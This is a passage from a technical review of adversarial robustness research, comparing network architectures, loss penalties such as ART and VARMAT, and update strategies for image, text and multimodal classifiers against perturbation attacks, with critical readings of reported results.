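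MAX from scratch has the best union accuracy, and the regularised sequence has the best average. Plain MAX updates take about as long as the regularised sequence and have slightly higher union accuracy, so ALR's main advantage here is 4 more points of clean accuracy. The timings are rough. Dai and colleagues count the time for training from scratch only up to the best epoch. They also report a shorter time for the first stage with ALR, which would reduce the sequence's total from 26.86 to 20.84 hours.

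Comparing total hours also leaves out the main advantage of updating, which is that the deployed network is vulnerable to a new attack for less time. When recolouring appears, the regularised sequence takes 3.35 hours to adapt, while training with MAX from scratch would take about two and a half days.

The choice of first attack can matter more than the penalty. When Dai and colleagues started with ℓ∞ and then added StAdv, recolouring and ℓ2, plain MAX updates reached 41.48% union accuracy, higher than training with MAX from scratch. With error-based sampling, ALR raised union accuracy by only one point in this sequence, from 37.23% to 38.24%, compared with 5.5 points in the sequence that began with ℓ2. A network of this size can therefore exceed 37.44% union accuracy, and training on all the attacks from the beginning may not give the best result.

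But this advantage for updating did not extend to the other two datasets. These are the union accuracies for the sequence that starts with ℓ2:

| Dataset | From scratch, MAX | Error-based updates | Error-based updates with ALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.44% | 29.44% | 34.92% |
| ImageNette | 55.31% | 36.31% | 42.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.74% | 10.57% | 8.11% |

ALR closes about a third of the gap to training from scratch on ImageNette, but makes union accuracy worse on CIFAR-100. Training from scratch also had better average accuracy on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, even random sampling from scratch reached 14.57% union accuracy in 22.87 hours, while the regularised sequence took 31.56 hours in total. A defender with a task like this could deploy the quick update first and replace it once a network trained from scratch is ready.

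The noise penalties, which need less compute, don't help with updates. On ImageNette, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned networks for 144 pairs of first and new attacks, adding a penalty only during the update. ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs, by as much as 8.66 points when Kaleidoscope followed StAdv, though usually with some loss of clean accuracy. Uniform noise lowered union accuracy for many pairs. Updates are meant to improve accuracy under the training attacks, but Dai and colleagues suggest that noise lowers it, as it did in the first stage.

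## Choosing the network architecture

The comparisons so far mostly kept the network fixed and varied the loss or the attacks, but researchers have also varied the network while keeping the training fixed. On ImageNet, a better design can raise accuracy under AutoAttack by nine points, but on CIFAR-10 similar changes sometimes add less than half a point.

### Making the comparison fair

Larger networks usually gain more from adversarial training, so a new design that adds parameters may be more robust only because it is larger. In *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), enlarging the filters of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from 3×3 to 7×7 raised ImageNet accuracy under ten-step PGD from 30.43% to 34.67%, but it also increased the parameters from 26 million to 76 million. The paper later expanded a network with 46 million parameters and 42.06% accuracy to 104 million parameters.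 Using the added parameters for larger filters lowered accuracy to 40.70%, while using them for extra width raised it to 43.81%.

Two networks with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of computation. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares networks that need about the same number of arithmetic operations per image. In its tables, the wide networks WRN-34-12 and WRN-34-R have 67 and 68 million parameters, but WRN-34-R needs twice as many operations.

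Every network should also be trained the same way, but no recipe suits all of them equally. *RobArch* and *Robust Principles*, both from the same group, screen designs on ImageNet with a short single-step recipe and then retrain the best ones with multi-step PGD. Under the single-step recipe, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T reached only 10.51% accuracy against ten-step PGD. Peng and colleagues also list a published ConvNeXt-T, trained with a recipe adapted to it, that reached 41.60% under AutoAttack, a harder test at the same perturbation budget.

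Single-step training can also collapse, as it did in the experiments on catastrophic overfitting. In *RobArch*, shrinking the filters in ResNet-50's first layer from 7×7 to 5×5 or 3×3 produced a network with no robustness, because training had overfitted to FGSM. A design can therefore do badly when screened with single-step training even if multi-step training would make it robust.

### Depth and width

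ResNet-50 begins with a stem, a few layers that shrink the image, followed by four stages. Each stage is a chain of blocks, and each block has a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The depth D of a stage is its number of blocks. Its width W is the number of channels, or separate filter outputs, in each block's 3×3 convolution. Peng and colleagues combine the two in a width-depth ratio, which for a network with n stages is

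$$\frac{W_1/D_1 + W_2/D_2 + \dots + W_{n-1}/D_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

The formula leaves out the last stage because making that stage smaller improves robustness. The first three stages of ResNet-50 have 64, 128 and 256 channels and 3, 4 and 6 blocks, so its ratio is (64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6)/3 = 32.

To find a good width-to-depth ratio, Peng and colleagues trained randomly chosen networks about the size of ResNet-50, with three to six stages. Accuracy tended to fall as the ratio rose, both on clean images and under PGD. They took the most accurate 10% of the networks at each of three attack budgets, and the ratios common to all three groups ranged from 7.5 to 13.5.

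ResNet-50 is too wide and too shallow for adversarial training. Peng and colleagues changed the number of blocks in its four stages from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 5, 8, 13 and 1, and narrowed the stages to 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels. This brought the width-to-depth ratio to about 9.0 and barely changed the number of parameters. Accuracy under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255 rose from 30.59% to 33.87%, and clean accuracy rose from 56.05% to 57.85%.

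Ratios near zero made training unstable. In *RobArch*, robustness increased with depth until single-step training collapsed, so the lower end of the range may partly reflect the training method. But Huang and colleagues found a similar limit with multi-step training. They trained more than 1,200 networks, including 343 combinations of stage depths and 512 combinations of stage widths on CIFAR-10. Total depth and total width predicted robustness poorly, but their distribution between stages mattered a lot. The best networks had a small last stage, with stage depths in a ratio of about 2:2:1 and widths in a ratio of about 2:2.5:1.

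Huang and colleagues then varied total depth against total width while keeping the number of operations fixed. They measured width by widening factors, multiples of a base width for each stage. Robust accuracy peaked at a depth-to-width ratio of 7:3 and fell quickly in deeper, narrower networks.

This rule leads to a network shape similar to the one favored by the width-depth ratio, though the two rules look quite different. Huang and colleagues' smallest network built with it has 14, 14 and 7 blocks and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. With the usual base widths of 16 and 32 channels, its first two stages have 80 and 224 channels, so its width-depth ratio is (80/14 + 224/14)/2, or about 10.9. The same calculation gives 60 for WRN-28-10. Two groups thus reached nearly the same recommendation using different datasets and training methods, so it is the best-supported design choice here.

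### The stem

Peng and colleagues also tested single changes to the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using the same single-step training and a PGD budget of 4/255:

| Change | Clean | PGD | Change in PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.05% | 30.59% | – |
| Later downsampling | 57.08% | 33.08% | +2.49 |
| 4×4 patches without overlap | 55.40% | 31.68% | +1.09 |
| 4×4 patches at every pixel | 56.72% | 33.20% | +2.61 |
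| 96 stem channels instead of 64 | 57.29% | 32.06% | +1.47 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation, r = 4 | 57.83% | 32.64% | +2.05 |
| GELU activation | 57.48% | 33.12% | +2.53 |
| SiLU activation | 58.19% | 34.07% | +3.48 |
| PReLU activation | 55.81% | 30.38% | −0.21 |
| PSiLU activation | 56.38% | 33.76% | +3.17 |
| PSSiLU activation | 57.43% | 32.22% | +1.63 |

Peng and colleagues ran the unchanged network several times with different random seeds, and its PGD accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The drop in accuracy with PReLU is therefore too small to mean much, but most of the other changes are much larger than this variation.

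ResNet-50's stem halves the image's height and width twice before the first block. Downsampling later, by moving the second halving into the first stage, lets the network process more detail before discarding it. Many transformers instead first cut the image into separate patches. In ResNet-50, separate 4×4 patches helped less than later downsampling, but overlapping patches helped as much. PGD accuracy rose steadily as the distance between neighbouring patches fell from four pixels to one, so overlap seems to matter more here than the choice between patches and ordinary filters. Widening the stem from 64 to 96 channels adds only about 10,000 parameters.

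### Squeeze-and-excitation

A squeeze-and-excitation block adjusts the strength of each channel. It averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through two small layers to get a factor between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies each channel by its factor. The reduction ratio r determines how much the first layer compresses the averages. With 256 channels, r = 4 leaves 64 numbers and r = 16 leaves 16.

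With r = 4, this block raised ResNet-50's PGD accuracy on ImageNet by 2.05 points but added 2.2 million parameters. When Peng and colleagues added it to an improved network and narrowed the other layers to offset the extra parameters, accuracy still rose by 1.53 points.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. Adding the standard block with r = 16 to a network of 265 million parameters lowered its accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 57.49% to 56.87%. Peng and colleagues suspected the reduction ratio, so they tried six values in WRN-22-10, a smaller wide network, on the same dataset:

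| Reduction ratio | Clean | AutoAttack | Twenty-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 83.82% | 48.38% | 52.64% |
| 2 | 86.95% | 49.14% | 53.48% |
| 4 | 86.75% | 49.13% | 53.52% |
| 8 | 86.48% | 49.11% | 53.39% |
| 16 | 84.97% | 48.89% | 53.04% |
| 32 | 83.61% | 48.20% | 52.24% |
| 64 | 82.90% | 47.44% | 51.43% |

Strong compression hurts, but r = 16 still helps in this network, so the reduction ratio alone can't explain the drop in accuracy that Huang and colleagues saw. The block's position doesn't explain it either, because accuracy still fell by 0.39 points when they placed the block directly after the 3×3 convolution, as Peng and colleagues do on ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 experiments also differ in network size, block design and training loss (TRADES in one, plain adversarial training in the other). No experiment separates these factors, so the disagreement is unresolved.

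Huang and colleagues' remedy is a shortcut around the squeeze-and-excitation block. If the block multiplies a channel x by a factor s, the shortcut changes the output from sx to x + sx = (1 + s)x. The channel's multiplier then lies between 1 and 2, so the block can no longer switch a channel off. With this shortcut, PGD accuracy rose by 0.28 to 0.49 points for reduction ratios r from 16 to 64. Peng and colleagues consider the shortcut unnecessary if r is small. A developer could start with r = 4 and try the shortcut if the standard block lowers robust accuracy.

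### Activation functions

An activation function is the nonlinear step between layers. ReLU, the usual choice in convolutional networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. SiLU multiplies each number x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so its slope changes gradually. GELU is a similar smooth function. Smoothness is supposed to help because adversarial training uses gradients both to find perturbations and to update the weights.

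On ImageNet, SiLU produced the largest gain of any single change in the table. But on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Huang and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each activation function and found that ReLU did as well as or better than the smooth functions in most cases. SiLU beat ReLU on CIFAR-10 only under a more elaborate recipe, with weight averaging and 400 epochs instead of 100.

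Weight decay explains some of the conflict between earlier studies. Smooth activation functions worked well for Huang and colleagues only when they exempted the scaling parameters of batch normalisation, a step that standardises each channel's values, from weight decay. Peng and colleagues regard this exemption as the correct implementation anyway. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, since SiLU helped on ImageNet after only 15 epochs. For small images, SiLU is worth testing against ReLU under the intended training recipe.

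PReLU, PSiLU and PSSiLU have extra parameters that the network learns. On CIFAR-10, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal found that PSiLU and PSSiLU beat SiLU in WRN-28-10 but did worse in ResNet-18. On ImageNet, *RobArch* reports that PSiLU trails SiLU by 0.31 points in robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 but leads by 15.40% to 14.68% at 8/255. Its conclusion that parametric functions are less robust than the plain versions is therefore too strong for PSiLU. SiLU is a sensible default because it is simpler and has higher clean accuracy, but these results don't show that learned parameters harm robustness.

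Reducing the number of activations more clearly hurts robustness. ResNet-50 has three activations per block. Removing one lowered PGD accuracy to 29.00% on average, and removing two lowered it to 24.84%.

### Combined gains on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The gains from separate changes don't add up. Measured one at a time, the new depths and widths, the two stem changes, squeeze-and-excitation and SiLU improve ResNet-50's PGD accuracy by a total of 12.8 points, but together they improve it by 9.1, from 30.59% to 39.65%. Some combinations do worse than any of their changes alone. *RobArch* describes three changes to the widths inside ResNet-50 that each raised PGD accuracy to between 31.26% and 32.09%, but together reached only 31.04%.

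Peng and colleagues then trained the combined designs with stronger methods and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. In some CIFAR-10 runs, they added images from a generative model to the training data:

| Dataset | Network | Training | Original | Redesigned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | PGD | 34.96% | 44.14% | 9.18 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | PGD | 39.78% | 46.26% | 6.48 |
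| ImageNet | WRN-101-2 | PGD | 42.00% | 48.94% | 6.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | PGD | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | MART | 50.30% | 50.81% | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 1M generated images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | PGD | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 1M generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
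| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 50M generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

On ImageNet, the redesigned ResNet-50 is more robust than the original WRN-101-2, which has almost five times as many parameters. *RobArch* doesn't independently confirm these results, because its three final networks have exactly the same clean and AutoAttack accuracies.

The gains on CIFAR-10 are much smaller. Peng and colleagues selected their changes using ImageNet results, and some of them suit large images better. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so the wide networks' stems don't shrink it, and moving the downsampling to a later stage can't help. The original networks, number of classes and attack budgets also differ between the datasets. The ImageNet gains are therefore a good reason to test a design on another dataset, but they don't predict how much it will improve results there.

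The gain from redesigning an architecture depends on the loss term. Redesigning WRN-28-10 adds 3.51 points with plain adversarial training but only 0.31 with TRADES. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, however, the gain is larger with TRADES (1.32 points) than without it (0.97). Because gains from a loss and an architecture can overlap, as they do for WRN-28-10, a developer can't safely add together results from separate papers.

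More training data can also improve robustness more than a better architecture. Adding a million generated images and training for longer raised the original WRN-28-10 from 48.45% to 61.66%. With 50 million generated images, the benefit of redesigning the much larger WRN-70-16 shrank to 0.38 points, although it was still 1.39 points under twenty-step PGD.

Huang and colleagues achieved larger gains on CIFAR-10 with RobustResNets, a family of networks that use the 7:3 scaling rule and a new block. The block is a bottleneck, which narrows the data before the 3×3 convolution and widens it again afterwards. It also uses hierarchical convolution, which splits the channels into groups and passes each group's output to the next, and includes the squeeze-and-excitation shortcut. In a network the size of WRN-70-16, the bottleneck raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD by 0.7 points, hierarchical convolution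 added 2.0 and squeeze-and-excitation with the shortcut added 1.0.

With TRADES, rearranging the network improved accuracy under AutoAttack more than enlarging it did. The smallest RobustResNet, which has 19 million parameters, reached 54.42% accuracy. WRN-28-10 has 37 million parameters and needs about the same number of operations, but reached 51.66%. WRN-70-16 needs more than seven times as many operations as WRN-28-10 and reached only 52.80%.

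With the same loss, Peng and colleagues' redesigned WRN-28-10 reached 52.10%. The two groups' results for the original WRN-28-10 differ by only 0.13 points, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the RobustResNet design is better for CIFAR-10. Hierarchical convolution is a plausible reason, since Peng and colleagues don't use it.

Both groups test these designs only with ℓ∞ attacks, so their results don't show whether the redesigned networks also resist warping, recolouring or attacks limited by other norms.

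### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolution combines neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to let each patch draw on information from all the others. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained 20 convolutional, transformer and hybrid architectures on CIFAR-10, using the same ℓ∞ adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 for all of them.

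They then tested each network with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets were 1.5 and 40. These are some of the results, where union accuracy covers all the attacks:

| Network | Type | Clean | ℓ∞ (AutoAttack) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | transformer | 75.99% | 38.18% | 35.77% | 46.14% | 33.54% |
| CoAtNet | hybrid | 77.73% | 39.85% | 33.80% | 42.30% | 32.17% |
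| ViT | transformer | 78.76% | 38.00% | 30.86% | 39.27% | 29.24% |
| VGG | convolutional | 84.30% | 41.66% | 26.78% | 31.48% | 25.32% |
| Swin | transformer | 80.44% | 41.31% | 26.58% | 30.47% | 25.04% |
| WideResNet | convolutional | 89.54% | 44.13% | 22.55% | 23.68% | 20.88% |
| ResNet | convolutional | 87.92% | 45.40% | 17.52% | 15.90% | 14.32% |
| CvT | hybrid | 73.76% | 33.67% | 12.75% | 9.25% | 8.76% |

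The ResNet leads PVTv2 by 7 points under the ℓ∞ attack used in training, but trails it by 30 points under the ℓ1 attack. PVTv2 has about half as many parameters, so size doesn't explain its lead under ℓ1. But its clean accuracy is much lower, so if all errors are equally bad, PVTv2 is the better choice only when more than about 38% of inputs face the worst of these attacks.

The type of network is also a poor predictor of union accuracy by itself. VGG, an old convolutional design, scores slightly higher than the Swin transformer, and CvT, which has attention, scores lowest of all. Liu and colleagues also tested CoAtNet with three attention stages (30.30%), one (26.69%) and none (27.64%). Attention may help, but replacing all of it with convolutions lowered union accuracy by less than 3 points.

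Patch size has a larger effect. Shrinking PVTv2's patches from four pixels wide to one lowers its accuracy under the ℓ1 attack from 46.14% to 24.76%, but raises its ℓ∞ accuracy from 38.18% to 46.58% and its clean accuracy from 75.99% to 87.50%. With the smaller patches, the network still has its attention layers but behaves much more like a ResNet. Liu and colleagues suggest that small patches make a network rely on local texture, which fits the attack used in training well but doesn't carry over to other attacks.

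Their main theoretical explanation is that attention produces sparse weights, meaning that most weights are close to zero. For a linear classifier, they use a bound on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random labels. In its simplest form, it is

$$R_{\text{adv}} \le R + \varepsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here R is the complexity without an attack, R_adv is the complexity with one, d is the number of input values, n is the number of training examples, and Θ limits the ℓp norm of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072, the factor containing d is about 55 if Θ limits the ℓ2 norm, but 1 if it limits the ℓ1 norm. Limiting the ℓ1 norm favours sparse weights, so Liu and colleagues infer that sparsity helps robustness generalise.

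This doesn't explain the results well. In the linear classifier from earlier, concentrating the weights on one input helped against an ℓ∞ attack but hurt against an ℓ1 attack, and the transformers show the opposite pattern. A deep network may behave differently, but a direct test gave only modest support. When Liu and colleagues used an ℓ1 penalty to encourage sparse weights in the ResNet, its union accuracy rose by only about 2 points, compared with a 19-point gap to PVTv2.

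The advantage also shrinks on ImageNet. A ViT reached 24.77% union accuracy there and a ResNet 20.08%, so the gap fell from about 15 points on CIFAR-10 to less than 5. Under ℓ∞ attacks alone, the ranking on ImageNet depends on how well each network is designed and trained. XCiT, a family of transformers with its own training recipe, provides a good comparison with the redesigned networks:

| Parameters | Transformer | Its clean accuracy | Its AutoAttack accuracy | Redesigned network | Its clean accuracy | Its AutoAttack accuracy |
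|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26M | XCiT-S12 | 72.34% | 41.78% | ResNet-50 | 70.17% | 44.14% |
| 46M | XCiT-M12 | 74.04% | 45.24% | ResNet-101 | 71.88% | 46.26% |
| 104M | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% | WRN-101-2 | 73.44% | 48.94% |

The redesigned ResNet-50 is more robust than XCiT-S12 without using attention, although an ordinary ResNet-50, at 34.96%, is far less robust than XCiT-S12. For a known ℓ∞ attack, a developer therefore has little reason to prefer either transformers or convolutional networks on principle. For attacks in several norms, the CIFAR-10 results suggest that transformers with fairly large patches are worth trying if their lower clean accuracy is acceptable.

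### Searching for an architecture automatically

Automated search can try designs that a person would not think of, but it needs a lot of computation, especially if every candidate requires adversarial training. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) avoid the extra computation by training candidates on clean images only. They also argue that adversarial training during the search would hide how much robustness comes from the architecture.

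NERO-Net searches by evolution. It trains a small population of convolutional networks, keeps the best one, and creates new candidates by adding, copying or removing layers and changing their connections and settings. The score for each candidate is

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \times A}{C + \beta^2 A}$$

C is clean accuracy, and A is the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under FGSM. The coefficient β sets the weight of clean accuracy. With β = 1, a network with C = 0.9 and A = 0.3 scores 0.45. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has C = 0.1 and A = 1, because FGSM never changes its output. It scores 0.18, which might beat other weak candidates early in the search. NERO-Net therefore starts by scoring clean accuracy alone, and penalises any network that assigns more than 90% of images to one class.

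The best network had 87% clean accuracy and 33% accuracy under FGSM at the end of the search. Further training on clean images raised these to 93% and 47%. An FGSM accuracy of 47% is unusual for a network that has never trained on attacked images, but FGSM is a weak test. Valentim and colleagues chose it because they expected stronger attacks to reduce every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving no basis for selection. The 47% may therefore reflect a loss surface on which a single gradient step fails to find an effective perturbation.

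After adversarial training, the network reached about 40% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.45% for the ordinary WRN-28-10 in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Training details and network sizes may differ, but this result is no evidence that choosing architectures by their FGSM accuracy after normal training finds ones that gain more from adversarial training.

Other searches have done better. AdvRush favours architectures whose loss changes smoothly with the input. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a network it found reached 52.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.66% for WRN-28-10. The smallest RobustResNet, designed by hand from the results of controlled experiments, reached 54.42% with fewer parameters than either network.

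### A loss term for attention layers

A loss term can also target a particular part of an architecture. *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) penalises the sensitivity of attention layers to their inputs. The penalty needs no adversarial examples, so it isn't specific to one attack, but it works only in networks with attention.

Suppose an attention layer receives a table X with one row for each word or image patch, and produces another table Z. Bouri and colleagues define an attention sensitivity tensor, A, whose entries limit how strongly each output can respond to each input:

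$$\left|\frac{\partial Z[i,f]}{\partial X[j,g]}\right| \le A[i,f,j,g]$$

The indices i and j select rows, while f and g select numbers within them. If a perturbation δ changes the input, output Z[i,f] can move by at most the sum of A[i,f,j,g] × |δ[j,g]| over all inputs. For example, if an output depends on two inputs with limits of 0.5 and 0.2, and each input changes by at most 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.07. Training adds up all the entries of A across the attention layers to get a penalty R, and minimises

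$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE} + \lambda R$$

where CE is the ordinary cross-entropy. This resembles the input-gradient penalty, except that it limits the response of the attention layers instead of the response of the loss. It also uses the largest possible gradient over a set of inputs, so a layer can't reduce the penalty by being flat only at the training examples. But the limit applies to the output of an attention layer. It doesn't by itself guarantee that the predicted class stays the same, because the other layers can amplify a small change.

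Bouri and colleagues tested the penalty on film reviews from IMDB with BERT. They attacked 1,000 reviews with TextFooler and two other attacks that replace or alter words:

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Best earlier result for each attack | – | 84.4% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |

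The lead over the best earlier method under TextFooler is nine reviews out of 1,000, which could be chance. The leads under the other two attacks are too large to be chance. Bouri and colleagues also report that ART trains more than ten times faster than adversarial training methods for text.

The evidence for images is weaker. Bouri and colleagues report gains of 5 to 25 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, and training takes only 1.25 times as long as usual. But their main image tests use FGSM and a version of PGD called PGD-2, with a budget of 8/255. A penalty that flattens the network's response can also cause gradient masking, so AutoAttack would be a much better test.

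The paper's title describes ART as a method for "multi-modal robustness", but the experiments test BERT only on text and three vision transformers only on images. No experiment tests a model that reads both or an attack that perturbs text and image together.

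## Models that fuse several inputs: protecting the most vulnerable one

Many models take several kinds of input, called modalities, such as video, sound and text. They usually encode each one separately and then combine the results, a step called fusion. Some models join the encoded features and pass them through further layers, while others make a prediction from each input and average the logits. Ordinary fusion doesn't limit how much a single input can affect the output, so an attack on one input can change the prediction even when the others still support the right answer.

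Suppose a model averages three margins, one each from video, sound and text, where a positive margin favours the correct class. On a clean example all three are 2, so the average is 2. If an attack pushes the video margin to −7, the average falls to −1 and the model is wrong, although the sound and text inputs are clean and still favour the correct class. A majority vote among the three inputs would still have picked the correct class.

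Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, found that real models fail in this way. In one task, a model must name the action in first-person kitchen videos from the EPIC-Kitchens dataset, using the frames, the motion between frames and the sound. A model that joins the three sets of features named 30.2% of actions correctly on clean clips. Ten-step PGD on any one input cut accuracy to 0.0%, and averaging the predictions did no better.

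The attacker doesn't need to know how the model combines its inputs. Yang and colleagues also computed perturbations against classifiers that used only one input, then gave the full model the perturbed input along with two clean ones. Its accuracy was at most 0.4%.

### Measuring how vulnerable each modality is

Some modalities are easier to attack than others. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this difference to design an attack and a defence called VARMAT. They use feature-space perturbations, which change the encoded form of an input instead of the input itself. This lets them treat every modality the same way, including those that a dataset supplies only as ready-made features.

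The budget for modality m is a share of the size of its features:

$$\|\delta_m\|_F \le w_m\,\lambda\,\|x_m\|_F, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1$$

Here x_m is the table of features, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The attack strength λ sets the overall budget, and the weights w_m divide it among modalities. With three modalities, equal weights and λ = 0.5, an attacker can change each table by up to a sixth of its norm.

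If the loss is roughly linear, the best single step in each modality follows the gradient, and the loss rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m\,\|\nabla_{x_m} L\|_F\,\|x_m\|_F$$

A modality's vulnerability is the product of its gradient norm and its feature norm. The gradient norm measures how much the loss rises per unit of change, and the feature norm determines how large a change the budget allows. One forward and one backward pass give both norms.

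To set the weights, the attack divides each input's vulnerability by the total and then applies a softmax with a temperature T. If the vulnerabilities of video, sound and text are 6, 2 and 2, their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. At T = 0.5, dividing the shares by T gives 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, whose exponentials are about 3.32, 1.49 and 1.49. Dividing these by their sum gives weights of about 0.53, 0.24 and 0.24. A lower temperature concentrates the budget on the most vulnerable input, so at T = 0.1 video would get about 96% of it.

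With λ = 0.2, the formula predicts that the loss rises by 0.67 with equal weights, 0.82 with the weights at T = 0.5, and 1.2 with the whole budget on video. Under the linear formula, the predicted rise is therefore always largest when the whole budget goes to the most vulnerable modality. Spreading the budget may still be wise in practice, because the approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows.

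Shifting the budget makes some attacks much stronger. It lowered accuracy under PGD from 61.73% to 53.63% on one adversarially trained network, but only from 55.76% to 55.12% on another.

### A penalty on gradient norms alone

VARMAT doesn't use these weights in training. It adds a penalty to the loss of fast, single-step adversarial training:

$$L_{\text{Reg}} = \beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|_F$$

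This is the input-gradient penalty again, computed on encoded features with a separate norm for each modality. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the most vulnerable modalities contribute most to the sum and so get the most attention. That holds only partly, because the penalty leaves out the feature norm. In the example, the products 6, 2 and 2 could come from these values:

| Modality | Gradient norm | Feature norm | Vulnerability | Contribution to the penalty, with β = 1 |
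|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Sound | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Text | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

Text is as vulnerable as sound but contributes only a fifth as much to the penalty.

### What the headline gains measure

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested VARMAT on HighMMT, a transformer designed for many kinds of input, with three datasets. CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) and UR-FUNNY (humour) combine video, sound and text, while AVMNIST pairs images of digits with audio. They added the penalty to four fast training methods. FGSM-RS starts each perturbation at random, and the other three reuse information from earlier epochs. An example counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly both with and without the attack. These are the results under ten-step PGD with λ = 0.5, without the penalty and then with it:

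| Base method | CMU-MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | AVMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.76% → 68.49% | 40.45% → 56.43% | 1.78% → 3.08% |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77% → 68.58% | 49.43% → 57.18% | 0.35% → 11.08% |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79% → 67.46% | 46.50% → 54.25% | 1.22% → 4.50% |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73% → 65.58% | 41.21% → 59.55% | 1.17% → 5.70% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on the three datasets. These are percentage points, and each is the largest gain on its dataset across all combinations of base method and attack. The first is the rise in accuracy from 55.76% to 68.49% in the table. The second is FGSM-PCO's rise from 35.82% to 58.03% under the version of PGD that shifts the budget between modalities. The third is FGSM-EP's rise from 1.55% to 12.74% under the single-step version of that attack.

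Averaged over the four base methods, the gains under PGD are 6.3, 12.5 and 5.0 points, about half the headline figures. The penalty improved the result in every cell of the table, which is good evidence that it helps against this attack. But on AVMNIST the resulting networks still misclassify about 90% or more of the images, and the network with the largest gain lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy. On the other two datasets, clean accuracy changed by less than 2 points. The best network on UR-FUNNY is less than 10 points more accurate than a model that always gives the same answer, which would be right about half the time under any attack because the dataset has two classes of about equal size.

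All the networks trained against attacks with λ = 0.01, a fiftieth of the test strength in the table. When tested at λ = 0.2, the gains under PGD on CMU-MOSEI shrink to between 1.1 and 3.6 points. The penalty may partly be making up for a weak training attack, which could be tested by comparing these results with those of a network trained without the penalty at a larger λ.

The attack is also fairly weak. Each of PGD's ten steps is a tenth of the budget, so the perturbation reaches the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. Mądry and colleagues' seven steps added up to almost twice their budget, which left room for steps in different directions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used only FGSM, PGD and the budget-shifting versions of both. All of these attacks use gradients, so gradient masking could explain some of the gain.

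### Why the penalty leaves out the feature norm

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried several other ways to use the differences in vulnerability. These are the accuracies on CMU-MOSEI under PGD with λ = 0.5:

| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.76% | 63.77% | 63.79% | 61.73% |
| Attack only video, the most vulnerable modality | 51.88% | 59.96% | 62.76% | 64.98% |
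| Shift the training attack's budget by vulnerability | 35.54% | 17.51% | 52.14% | 26.60% |
| Penalise only the most vulnerable modality | 62.63% | 66.79% | 65.15% | 63.45% |
| Penalise every gradient norm (VARMAT) | 68.49% | 68.58% | 67.46% | 65.58% |
| Penalise gradient norm × feature norm | 75.83% | 74.52% | 74.31% | 72.80% |

Concentrating on the weakest modality is a poor strategy. For three of the four base methods, training against attacks on video alone worked less well than training against attacks on all modalities. Penalising one modality also worked less well than penalising all of them.

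Shifting the budget during training gave the worst results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain that it conflicts with methods that reuse earlier perturbations, since a modality's budget may have changed by the next epoch. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by 20 points with FGSM-RS, which they say reuses nothing from earlier epochs.

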